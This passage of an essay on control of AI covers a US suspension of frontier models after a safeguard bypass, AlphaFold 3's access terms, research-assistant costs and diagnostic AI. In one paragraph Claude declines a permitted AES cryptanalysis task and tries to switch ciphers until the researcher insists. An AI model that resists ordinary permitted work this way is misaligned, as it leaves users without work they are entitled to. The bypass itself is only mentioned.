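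A longer-established service would have been harder to lose. The hospital that produces 500,000 letters a year would need about 25,000 during an 18-day suspension. If it had no substitute and staff took ten minutes to write each letter, the work would take about 4,100 hours, or more than 40 people working full time until the service returned. At the price of Claude Opus 5.5, the suspended model would have cost the hospital about $1,500 for the same period. The cheaper a service is, the less useful a user's bill is for estimating what an interruption would cost. A hospital that had already tested a second model, or ran an open-weight one itself, could avoid most of the extra work.

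### Was the order justified?

Officials had a serious reason to worry. Mythos 5 was better at attacking software than any other model, and Fable 5, which anyone could buy, differed from it only in its safeguards. If the bypass had unlocked all of the model's abilities, attackers could have done lasting damage before Anthropic fixed it, and that damage would have been harder to reverse than a mistaken suspension. Mayer Brown criticizes the order's legal reach but accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for its concern.

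Later evidence suggests that this bypass added little danger. Anthropic tested weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and those models found the same flaws in the software that Amazon's researchers had examined. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the *New York Times* reported that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading because weaker models could find the same flaws. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had asked the government to lift the restrictions, arguing that it was taking the best tools from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. This evidence does not show that officials could have known on the evening of 12 June that the added danger was small, but a short technical review might have revealed it.

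Anthropic agreed that a government should be able to block a dangerous model. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic objected to how the government had acted, and wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company would then know in advance what standard its model had to meet, and its competitors would have to meet the same standard. That would suit Anthropic commercially, but it would also protect users from an arbitrary decision. The government had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year in a dispute with the Pentagon, and without a published standard, outsiders could not rule out that the dispute had influenced the order.

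Many politicians abroad cared less about the government's motives than about its ability to do this. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on foreign technology "can be unplugged overnight". Christakis rejects the claim that Washington aimed a "kill switch" at Europe, since Americans lost the models too. That shared loss does not make an outage less harmful to a French hospital, however. Christakis also thinks that giving up the models voluntarily would leave European banks and hospitals easier to attack, but he accepts that one government's decision was enough to remove a frontier model from the whole world.

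### What governments did afterwards

On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for his evidence, his legal basis and the criteria for restoring access. They also asked whether he had judged other companies' models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risk.

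Kessler expected further rules and pointed to an executive order of 2 June as the current framework. Under that order, developers can voluntarily give the government a frontier model up to 30 days before release. When asked what would happen if a company declined, he said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal". A developer that declines still risks a letter like the one Anthropic received.

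The government could also influence a release without issuing an order. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners at the administration's request. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to help with testing and a significant amount of compute. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) argues that controlling access this way turns companies into gatekeepers, because they have to judge who their users are and what they intend. A foreign ministry that wants the best model therefore has to satisfy a company that is trying to satisfy Washington.

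The European Commission began assessing the order's effects and insisted that such measures not discriminate against partners. It is also working with ENISA on a plan for access to advanced models that includes a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026. The platform may resolve some of the security concerns that slowed ENISA's negotiations, but European testers will still need developers to supply the models. The Commission's larger package on technological sovereignty and Canada's new AI strategy both came out before 12 June, so neither was a response to the suspension, but the suspension gave supporters of both a vivid example.

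By late November, security teams and life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's verification programmes. It cost $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a fifth less than Mythos 5 had cost in June. Customers still needed Anthropic's approval. On 30 November, Anthropic announced in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) that verified security teams in the US public sector could use the model through a section of Amazon's cloud reserved for government work.

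## Science, from AlphaFold to AI research assistants

A protein's function depends largely on its three-dimensional shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2021 Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, an AI model that predicts the shape from the protein's chemical sequence, and published its code. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute also opened a free database of predictions, which grew to more than 200 million structures in 2022. DeepMind at first barred commercial use of the model's weights but dropped that condition in January 2022. Anyone could then run AlphaFold 2, change it or build a business on it, and DeepMind could not withdraw it.

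### A free tool with new conditions

*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024. The new model also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, such as DNA and drugs, but DeepMind released neither its code nor its weights. Scientists had to use a DeepMind web server that limited the number and types of predictions they could make, according to a *Nature* report republished by the Indian government's AI portal, IndiaAI (2024). The server did not let them predict how proteins behave in the presence of potential drugs. Isomorphic Labs, a London company spun off from DeepMind, was using AlphaFold 3 to discover drugs. Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open* reports that DeepMind held that the server struck the right balance between helping research and protecting commercial interests.

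Many scientists disagreed. Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). He and nine others wrote to the journal that the paper's level of disclosure was "appropriate for an announcement on a company website", and more than 1,000 scientists signed the letter. Without the code, outsiders could not check the accuracy that DeepMind reported or run the model on thousands of proteins. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst* contrasted the outcry with the welcome for AlphaFold 2. Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind soon promised on X that academics would be able to download the model within six months. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, a commentary from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, welcomed the promise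 but pointed out that a post on X was not binding.

DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code on 11 November 2024, as it had promised. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics could request the weights. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told colleagues on a mailing list that this meant filling in a form and waiting two or three days for approval. The terms cover the model's predictions as well as its weights, and allow use only by or on behalf of non-commercial organisations, such as universities, charities and government bodies, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). They also forbid anyone to train a similar structure predictor on those predictions. The same terms still applied two years later, when *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) cited them as last modified on 9 November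 2024.

DeepMind controlled AlphaFold 3 by deciding who could use it and what they could do with it, not by charging for it, since the model was always free for academics. A professor may use AlphaFold 3 to study how a cancer protein binds to a molecule, but if she founds a company to turn the molecule into a drug, the company can't use the model or her predictions. DeepMind's sister company, Isomorphic Labs, can use the model commercially. This resembles market foreclosure, because DeepMind is withholding an input from Isomorphic's competitors.

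DeepMind had a reasonable case for some restriction. It had paid for the research, and drug discovery offers a way to earn the money back. A company that had to give away every scientific model might build fewer of them, or publish nothing about how they work. The AlphaFold 3 paper did describe the method, and other groups used it to build their own versions.

### The open versions

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology posted its paper on Boltz-1, roughly a fully open version of AlphaFold 3, on 20 November 2024. This was nine days after DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code and about six and a half months after the *Nature* paper. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) credits the dispute over access with spurring Boltz-1's development.

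| Release | Code | Weights | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, from January 2022 | Public | Public | Yes |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Withheld | Withheld | No |
| AlphaFold 3, from November 2024 | Public | Academics, on request | No |
| Boltz-1, from November 2024 | Public | Public | Yes |

The start-up Chai Discovery did the same with Chai-1 in 2024, and the OpenFold3 team followed with a preview version in 2025. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) also cites Protenix, from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and OpenDDE, an open-source "drug discovery engine" from Aureka Research. A drug company that DeepMind's terms exclude can therefore choose among several suppliers or run a model itself.

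In May 2026 *Benchmarking open-source tools* found that AlphaFold 3 was still better than Boltz at predicting structures. But the Boltz team had added features that AlphaFold 3 lacks. Boltz-2, announced in June 2025, estimates how strongly a molecule binds to its target, which a drug company needs to know to decide which of a thousand candidates to make and test. An optional "steering" step pushes atoms out of physically impossible positions. It makes the predictions more accurate but roughly doubles the running time.

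The open models also differ in accuracy. *Blitz* (2026), a paper on making such models faster, reports score ranges for Protenix and Boltz-1x, a variant of Boltz-1. On local backbone accuracy, where a perfect score is 1, Protenix scored 0.902 to 0.912 and Boltz-1x 0.888 to 0.897. On DockQ, which measures how closely a predicted contact between two proteins matches the real one, Protenix scored 0.391 to 0.424 and Boltz-1x 0.372 to 0.403. The DockQ ranges overlap slightly, and both are far from perfect. Drug companies care more about the contact between molecules than about the backbone, so they would still have to confirm promising predictions in the laboratory whichever model they used.

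Access to a model's code and weights lets scientists test and adapt it in ways that no server allows. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* compares AlphaFold 3 on three kinds of processor and reports that the same random starting number can lead to a different top-ranked structure. A laboratory that uses only DeepMind's server cannot run this comparison, because it can't choose the processor. Users of an open model can also adapt it to the machines they have. In October 2026 the maintainers of a community version of Boltz accepted an outsider's code for running the model on Intel's graphics chips, four days after receiving it. Laboratories that use this version depend a little less on Nvidia.

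### Why biologists could copy AlphaFold

DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive that anyone else could also use. Structural biologists have deposited their results there since the 1970s, and journals generally require them to do so. Governments and charities paid for most of this research. The archive also lets every developer check predictions against the same structures, once experiments have determined them.

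Training such a model costs little by the standards of frontier AI. For example, 256 chips running for 20 days at $3 an hour each would cost about $370,000. A university group or a start-up can raise that much or borrow the machines. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $130 million in 2023, roughly 350 times as much.

DeepMind's earlier openness also helped. The Boltz team trained Boltz-2 partly on high-confidence predictions from AlphaFold 2, which is distillation with the owner's permission. AlphaFold 3's terms forbid this use of its own predictions. Anyone rebuilding the next generation of these tools can still use the Protein Data Bank and AlphaFold 2, but not the best predictions available.

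General research assistants are harder to copy. These models, such as Claude and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, can read papers, write and run code, and attempt proofs. No public archive holds everything that goes into them, and even the developers of open-weight models rarely disclose their training data. A frontier training run also costs far more than a university can raise. The open-weight models that trail the best closed ones by a few months mostly come from large companies, so a university that uses one usually depends on a company's decision to publish it, whereas academics trained Boltz themselves.

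The difference depends as much on the kind of data as on whether the tool is general or specialised. If the next advance in drug design depends on structures that pharmaceutical companies keep secret, academics will be unable to reproduce it, however cheap computing gets. Gahntz's scenario of specialised models, in which power goes to whoever holds exclusive data, would then describe biology better than the story of Boltz.

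### What a research assistant costs

The AI that OpenAI's median researcher uses costs $2,400 a day at list prices, or $600,000 a year. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* roughly estimates that postdoctoral researchers, the junior scientists who do much of a university's research, earn around $50,000 a year. The same $600,000 would therefore pay the salaries of twelve postdocs, before overheads.

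It would also exceed many whole grants. The US National Institutes of Health has long let laboratories apply with a simplified budget if they ask for no more than $250,000 a year in direct costs. If just one researcher in a laboratory with a grant of that size used as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher, the year's money would run out after 104 working days, with nothing spent on salaries, equipment or chemicals.

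The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the agents behind this bill ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Dividing $2,400 by 5.7 gives about $420 per agent workday, around twice a postdoc's daily pay. This estimate is crude because it mixes a median with an average, and an agent can run all day without producing anything useful. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and "AI slop", but still valued the agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of the team's staff for three months of access to frontier agents.

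Universities can't simply copy this way of working, even if they agree with those researchers. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models. If half the price were profit margin, the same day's work would cost OpenAI $1,200 and a university $2,400. Most scientists also have less use for so much AI than people who write software all day. A field biologist waiting for a season's samples might need only $20 worth.

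A single research problem gives a fairer comparison. The July 2026 attack on HAWK, a digital-signature method, is a good example because Anthropic published what the attack cost. HAWK's designers include researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research centre CWI, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK had survived two years of expert review in a US government competition when an Anthropic researcher set Claude Mythos Preview to work on it.

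HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one until Claude did. One of its agents had rejected the idea as infeasible, and a second showed how to make it work. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers had intended. HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, so longer keys remove much of the reason to use it.

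The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at list prices, or 40% of that $250,000 grant. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on how to organise the work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* adds that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, since it extended well-known tools. A university could therefore have done the same without hiring a rare specialist, but it would have needed Anthropic's permission as well as the money, because Mythos Preview was available only to selected organisations.

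A university would also have taken a bigger risk. Suppose each attempt of this kind costs $100,000 and succeeds one time in five. A company that makes 20 attempts spends $2 million and can expect about four successes. A laboratory that can afford only one attempt has an 80% chance of having nothing to publish. Anthropic spread its risk in this way. After its first two results, it looked at other ciphers and found practical attacks on weakened versions of two of them.

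Falling prices help with the cost, but only after a delay. If the price of a given ability falls fivefold a year, which is the low end of the range in Gundlach and colleagues' summary, the HAWK search would cost $20,000 in mid-2027 and $4,000 in mid-2028. A graduate student might then be able to afford it, but would get no credit for repeating a break that had already been found.

### The cost of checking

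Someone also has to check AI output, and universities may have an advantage there. Claude found an attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher in a week. Two Anthropic researchers, neither a cryptographer, then took nearly a month to become confident it was correct. The company wrote that it was reaching the limits of its knowledge and that checking had taken up most of its researchers' time in recent months. It turned to academics to confirm its findings.

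OpenAI had the same problem in October, when it released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. One day later it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI. In mathematics, formal proofs that a computer can check greatly reduce the work of verifying results, but biology and medicine have nothing similar. A company that generates a thousand plausible hypotheses about a disease still needs hospitals, laboratories and patients to find out which are true. This is a strong argument for the view that institutions matter more than models, since control over laboratories and trained people is spread much more widely than control over chips.

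### A result from a model on sale

On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a problem that had been open for decades, using a model that OpenAI had put on sale that month. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the smallest total of some quantity, such as the length of cable needed to join a group of towns. The best earlier algorithm that made no random choices took about n × α(n) steps for a network of size n, where α(n) grows so slowly that it never exceeds four for any network people could build. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026) removes that factor, so the number of steps grows only in proportion to the network's size.

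The result is a considerable intellectual achievement, though the practical gain is small, especially because a fast randomized algorithm already existed. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife spent roughly two years on the problem. He also quotes the three researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra on its Ultra and Max settings. The researchers then verified, simplified and clarified the argument.

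This is good evidence against the view that only the companies' own researchers can now make discoveries with AI. Other papers on algorithms from the same weeks support it:

- In *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), the ideas behind two theorems came out of the researchers' discussions with GPT-6 Astra.
- *Constructive Arboricity in Almost-Linear Time for Dense Graphs* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra with helping to develop ideas and proofs in a large part of the paper.
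- For *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor helped with some of the proofs, and the researchers published computer-checkable versions.

OpenAI's models provided the mathematical help in all four papers. Google's Gemini appears once, as a writing aid. Four papers from one field are a small sample, and the researchers could presumably switch to Claude if OpenAI raised its prices. But researchers tend to copy what worked for their colleagues, so a field can come to depend on one supplier without anyone intending it.

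Theoretical computer science is also an unusually favourable case, because it needs no laboratory and the researchers could check the answer by reading it. They also had to recognise a good idea from the model, so people at universities with strong departments probably gain more from the same subscription than people who work alone. Disclosures in papers can't show how unequal access is between countries and institutions, because researchers who can't afford a good model have nothing to disclose. AI companies were also producing results of their own. On the day the spanning tree paper appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, a more famous problem in the same field.

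### How an owner can steer research

An AI company can influence what scientists study, without denying anyone access, by making its model more useful in some fields than in others. For example, Fable 5 was more useful to mathematicians than to biologists, because its safeguards passed most of the biologists' questions to an older model. The safeguards had a good reason, since knowledge that helps make a vaccine can also help make a weapon. But a student choosing between two projects may pick the one where the assistant is better, and many such choices would shift effort from one field to another. A public body that wanted the same shift would normally have to announce a programme and defend its budget.

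Companies also choose whom to help, as Anthropic did when it picked two computer scientists to work on its 3SUM algorithm. It also worked with academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin on CryptanalysisBench, a set of ciphers that tests how well models break codes. Such partnerships give academics resources they would otherwise lack, and the benchmark is useful to everyone in the field. They also direct good cryptographers towards measuring AI, which the company cares about. Governments and foundations have always influenced research with their money, but a public funding agency usually publishes its criteria and asks other scientists to judge the applications, while an AI company doesn't have to do either.

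Second, a company can change a field by choosing which problems to attack. The exponential-time hypothesis, proposed in 1999, held that a basic problem in logic takes exponentially long to solve, and computer scientists had derived many results from it. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic released its own proof soon afterwards. Researchers who had built on the hypothesis had to reconsider their work on a timetable the two companies set. OpenAI also arranged for three leading theorists, including the two who had proposed the hypothesis, to verify and study its proof, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

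Once a proof is public, its owner can't decide who explains it, extends it or finds a use for it. Within days of publication, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler versions of the argument, and the blog recommends starting with O'Donnell's. Neither was among the three theorists OpenAI had named as partners. By contrast, AlphaFold 3's terms give its owner a claim on every prediction a scientist makes with the tool.

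AI companies also gain influence, less visibly, from their customers' data. A scientist who discusses an unpublished idea with an assistant reveals it to the company that runs the model. Anthropic promised to use the data it kept from Fable 5's customers only for safety. A company that made a weaker promise and also did research could learn which problems its customers found promising and where they were stuck. In drug discovery, where the first to file a patent may win the whole market, that knowledge could be worth far more than the subscription. A laboratory can avoid this risk by running an open-weight model itself, but the assistant would be less capable.

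A model can also steer research in a direction that its owner never chose. When Anthropic's researcher first asked Claude to improve on known attacks on AES, it would not work on the problem and wrote that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied cipher in existence. Later it tried to switch to a different cipher. It found the attack only after the researcher insisted several times that it look for something new. Anthropic employees could use hundreds of millions of tokens on the problem despite the model's discouraging answers. A doctoral student paying by the token might have given up, and so might every other student who asked the same model.

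## Health and the ownership of diagnostic systems

Patients can rarely check a diagnosis the way a mathematician can check a proof from any model, so they rely on a doctor, a clinic or a regulator to judge the tool for them. Three different companies may own the model, the program that directs it and the software that holds the patient's records, and each can make some decisions about the patient's care.

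### How MAI-DxO reaches a diagnosis

Microsoft's MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator) is a program that leads a general-purpose language model through a diagnosis step by step. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how it makes one model play a panel of five doctors. "Dr. Hypothesis" keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and revises their probabilities after every new finding. "Dr. Test-Chooser" picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between those diseases. "Dr. Challenger" argues against the leading diagnosis and looks for evidence that could refute it. "Dr. Stewardship" proposes cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little. "Dr. Checklist" looks for inconsistencies.

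After this debate, the panel asks the patient questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. If it asks questions or orders tests, it debates again with the answers or results, until it is confident enough to stop.

The patients in Microsoft's tests are simulated. A second language model holds the full file of a real case and reveals a finding only when asked. If the panel orders a test that the original doctors never ran, this model makes up a plausible result, because a blank would hint that the panel was on the wrong track. Doctors reviewed 508 of its replies and found none that gave away the diagnosis. A third model marks the final answer from one to five, and four or more counts as correct. Each round of questions costs $300, the assumed price of a doctor's visit, and the test prices come from a large American health system's 2023 price list.

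In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without MAI-DxO's panel, identified antibiotic poisoning as a possible cause, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and gave a wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. With MAI-DxO directing it, the same model raised the possibility early on that he had swallowed something in the hospital. When questioned, he admitted drinking the sanitiser, and a few tests confirmed it, at a total cost of $795.

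### Results on simulated patients

*Science* published a larger version of the study on 22 October 2026. MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors scored 36% with access to textbooks and the internet, and 22% without it. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%.

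The gap on the hard cases overstates MAI-DxO's advantage over a hospital. The doctors were generalists working alone, but a real patient with an illness this puzzling would normally see a specialist or a team. The journal picks these cases because they are difficult and instructive, and none of the patients was healthy. Nori and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that they therefore could not measure false alarms. Suppose 10 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have a rare disease, and a system finds all 10 but also wrongly suspects the disease in 5% of the others. It would raise about 50 false alarms, five for every real case, and each might lead to a biopsy or a scan.

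The emergency cases partly meet this objection, because they are closer to ordinary work, and MAI-DxO kept most of its lead on them. But they were simulations, so nobody knows whether its diagnoses would have led to better treatment. Other research suggests that a model's final answer can look better than the reasoning that led to it. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a test in which researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, gave 21 models 29 standard cases in stages. Every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but the models did badly at listing the diseases a doctor should consider before reaching it. Doctors need that list early to decide what to test for first.

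### What Microsoft owns

MAI-DxO was still a research system when the *Science* paper came out. Microsoft planned to test it next at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where it would help decide which patients in the emergency waiting room need care most urgently, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). EconoTimes adds that patients would talk to the system while doctors assessed them independently, and that Microsoft gave no start date. Microsoft also decided to give researchers its evaluation code and its method of estimating costs (박, 2026, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*). These let outsiders test their own diagnostic systems but are not a copy of MAI-DxO.

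The coordinating program can run on rival companies' models. In 2025 Nori and colleagues tried it with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, and it raised their accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points. It helped weak models most, and raised o3's accuracy only from 78.6% to 81.9%, but it cut the cost of the tests o3 ordered from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. In the 2026 study OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best, and much of the improvement came from better underlying models, according to 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. So Microsoft owns the program that makes diagnosis more economical, but has depended largely on OpenAI's models for accuracy.

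Nori and colleagues argue that this design protects health systems from depending on one model and from having to keep up with every new version. That is true for whoever controls the coordinator. If Microsoft rented MAI-DxO to hospitals as a finished service, Microsoft could replace OpenAI's model with a cheaper one, but a hospital could do so only if Microsoft allowed it. But the 2025 paper describes the five roles in some detail, so a hospital with good programmers could probably build something similar, and might run it on an open-weight model on its own machines.

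Microsoft may not remain dependent on other developers' models. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* says the company is creating a frontier model for healthcare with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, and expects it to improve Copilot Health, Microsoft's health assistant. Microsoft would then own the model, the coordinator, the cloud and a product that patients use directly. That might make the service cheaper, but Microsoft would have less reason to keep the coordinator working well with Claude or Gemini.

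### An AI safety net in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised year of practice, see most of its patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when Penda gave some of these officers AI Consult, a tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

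AI Consult checks the clinician's work during a visit. Whenever the clinician finishes an important field in the electronic record, such as symptoms, diagnosis or medicines, the software sends the model what they have written so far. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggestion. Green means no concern, and yellow is a warning that the clinician may open or ignore. Red interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it before continuing but can still overrule it.

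Penda randomly assigned the clinicians at 15 clinics to work with the tool (57 clinicians) or without it (49). The study covered 39,849 visits between 30 January and 18 April 2025. A panel of 108 doctors then judged the written records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. The table covers the main period, which began on 1 March. The paper reports the reductions, and the error rates are calculated from those and from its figures for the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

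| Kind of error | Visits with an error, without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) |

The tool prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits. At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would mean roughly 29,000 fewer treatment errors. Even with the tool, the panel found fault with the treatment in about half the visits.

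The gains depended heavily on how Penda managed the tool. In February, when clinicians had received little more than initial training, they often left red warnings unresolved, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then made the software faster, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and showed clinicians how their handling of warnings compared with their peers'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%. It stayed at about 40% in the other group, where the software recorded warnings but did not display them. The model was the same throughout, which supports the view that institutions matter more than models. Penda's earlier use of simple decision trees, without any AI, also supports this view. Within a year of their introduction in 2019 and 2020, and with the help of other improvements,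 its clinicians went from following national guidelines 40% of the time to over 90%. However, the trees covered only some common conditions, while a language model can comment on any visit.

The study found no significant effect on how patients felt. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group. Only about 15,000 patients answered. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size would take about 24,000 answers in each group, roughly three times as many. Penda sees enough patients to collect that many in less than a year, and Korom and colleagues call for larger studies designed around patients' health. Patients' own reports may also be a poor measure of good care. Those who received an unsuitable medicine were less likely to look for care elsewhere than those who received only suitable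 ones, perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

Another reason for caution is that OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyse it and selected the doctors on the panel. Those doctors often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. They judged only the notes, and AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write longer ones, so some of the improvement, particularly in history-taking, may be better record-keeping. Random assignment and blind marking still make the study much stronger evidence about ordinary care than a simulation.

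Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. Two patients died after visits in which the tool had raised red warnings. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the group that could not see the warnings. The other was an infant with low oxygen levels, whose clinician was in the AI group. The tool had recommended oxygen, but the visit took place early in the study, when the display was unreliable, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw the advice.

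### What Penda could keep if the model changed

Penda does not own GPT-4o or the Easy Clinic software that holds its records. It has its staff's experience, its own test results and the instructions that adapt the model to Kenya, which include local guidelines, the diseases common in Nairobi and worked examples of when a warning should be red. None of this involved retraining the model, so Penda can switch to a different one.

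Penda's clinics could probably afford a price rise. They made more than 8,000 model calls a day. If each call uses 4,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, a year of calls would cost about $3,400 at the July 2026 price of OpenAI's small Luna model, or about one cent a visit. At the price of the larger Terra, it would cost about $34,000, or about nine cents a visit. The extra $30,000 would matter to an organisation that tries to keep care affordable, but it would not close the clinics.

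Changing the model version could do more damage. Penda's staff spent months adjusting the instructions so that red warnings appeared often enough to prevent mistakes but not so often that clinicians ignored them. At first the tool called for more detailed histories than a busy clinic could take and for tests that Penda did not have. A new model might apply the same instructions more strictly or respond too slowly. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because advice that arrives after the patient has left for the pharmacy is hard to act on. Reasoning models were better at difficult medical questions but took longer.

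Penda's "shadow mode", which recorded hidden warnings for the comparison group, offers a good way to prepare for such a change. It could run a new model in the background, so that Penda could compare its warnings with the old model's before any clinician saw them. This would work only if the supplier kept the old version running long enough. A clinic without a quality team or its own test cases would discover the differences only after it had started using the new model with patients.

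Penda's control over its data is also incomplete. It tells clinicians not to put names or other identifying details in their notes, but a check for the study found possible identifiers in about five of every 10,000 notes. Penda removed them before the researchers saw the notes. But during a visit, the text goes to the model within seconds, before a person could check it. At the same rate, 400,000 visits a year would produce about 200 notes with possible identifiers.

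### The company that holds the records

AI Consult works because Penda's record supplier helped to build it. An earlier version, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The later version ran automatically on every visit. Even a record company that owns no model could use this difference to put competing tools at a serious disadvantage without refusing them access. It could let its own tool run automatically and give the others only a button.

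The company best placed to do so in the United States is Epic, a private firm in Wisconsin whose software holds patients' records and which doctors use for much of their working day. KLAS Research, which surveys the market for health software, estimated that Epic had 42% of American acute-care hospitals at the end of 2024. Its share of hospital beds was higher, at 55%, because it is strongest among large hospitals. Replacing a record system takes a big hospital years and can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so leaving Epic is far harder than switching from GPT to Claude.

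Epic also sells its own AI tools. In August 2025 it presented three assistants: Art, which prepares information and drafts notes for doctors; Emmie, which answers patients; and Penny, which helps with billing. Since 2023 it has used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, so OpenAI is a supplier and Epic decides where OpenAI's models appear. Epic and its research partners have also trained models on the anonymised histories of 118 million patients, which hospitals using Epic's software had pooled. Few competitors could assemble a comparable dataset, so this market is close to Gahntz's Specialized Frontiers scenario.

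An outside company that wants to help doctors choose a treatment needs its tool to read the patient's record and, ideally, to write in it and appear on the doctor's screen at the right moment. The hospital can approve the tool, but Epic largely determines which of these connections are possible and how well they work. Cheap models do not weaken Epic's position and may strengthen it, because Epic can choose among more suppliers and pay them less. This is the kind of foreclosure risk that Besanson's model describes for the owners of AI models.

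The start-up Particle Health, which collects patients' records for other companies, sued Epic in September 2024. It alleged that Epic had cut off some of Particle's customers to keep Particle out of the market for software used by health insurers. Epic replied that some of those customers had obtained records by claiming to be treating patients when they wanted the records for other purposes. In September 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of Particle's claims and let others proceed as plausible enough to examine, without deciding whether they were true. The case is about records, not AI, but an AI company that needs records could have the same dispute.

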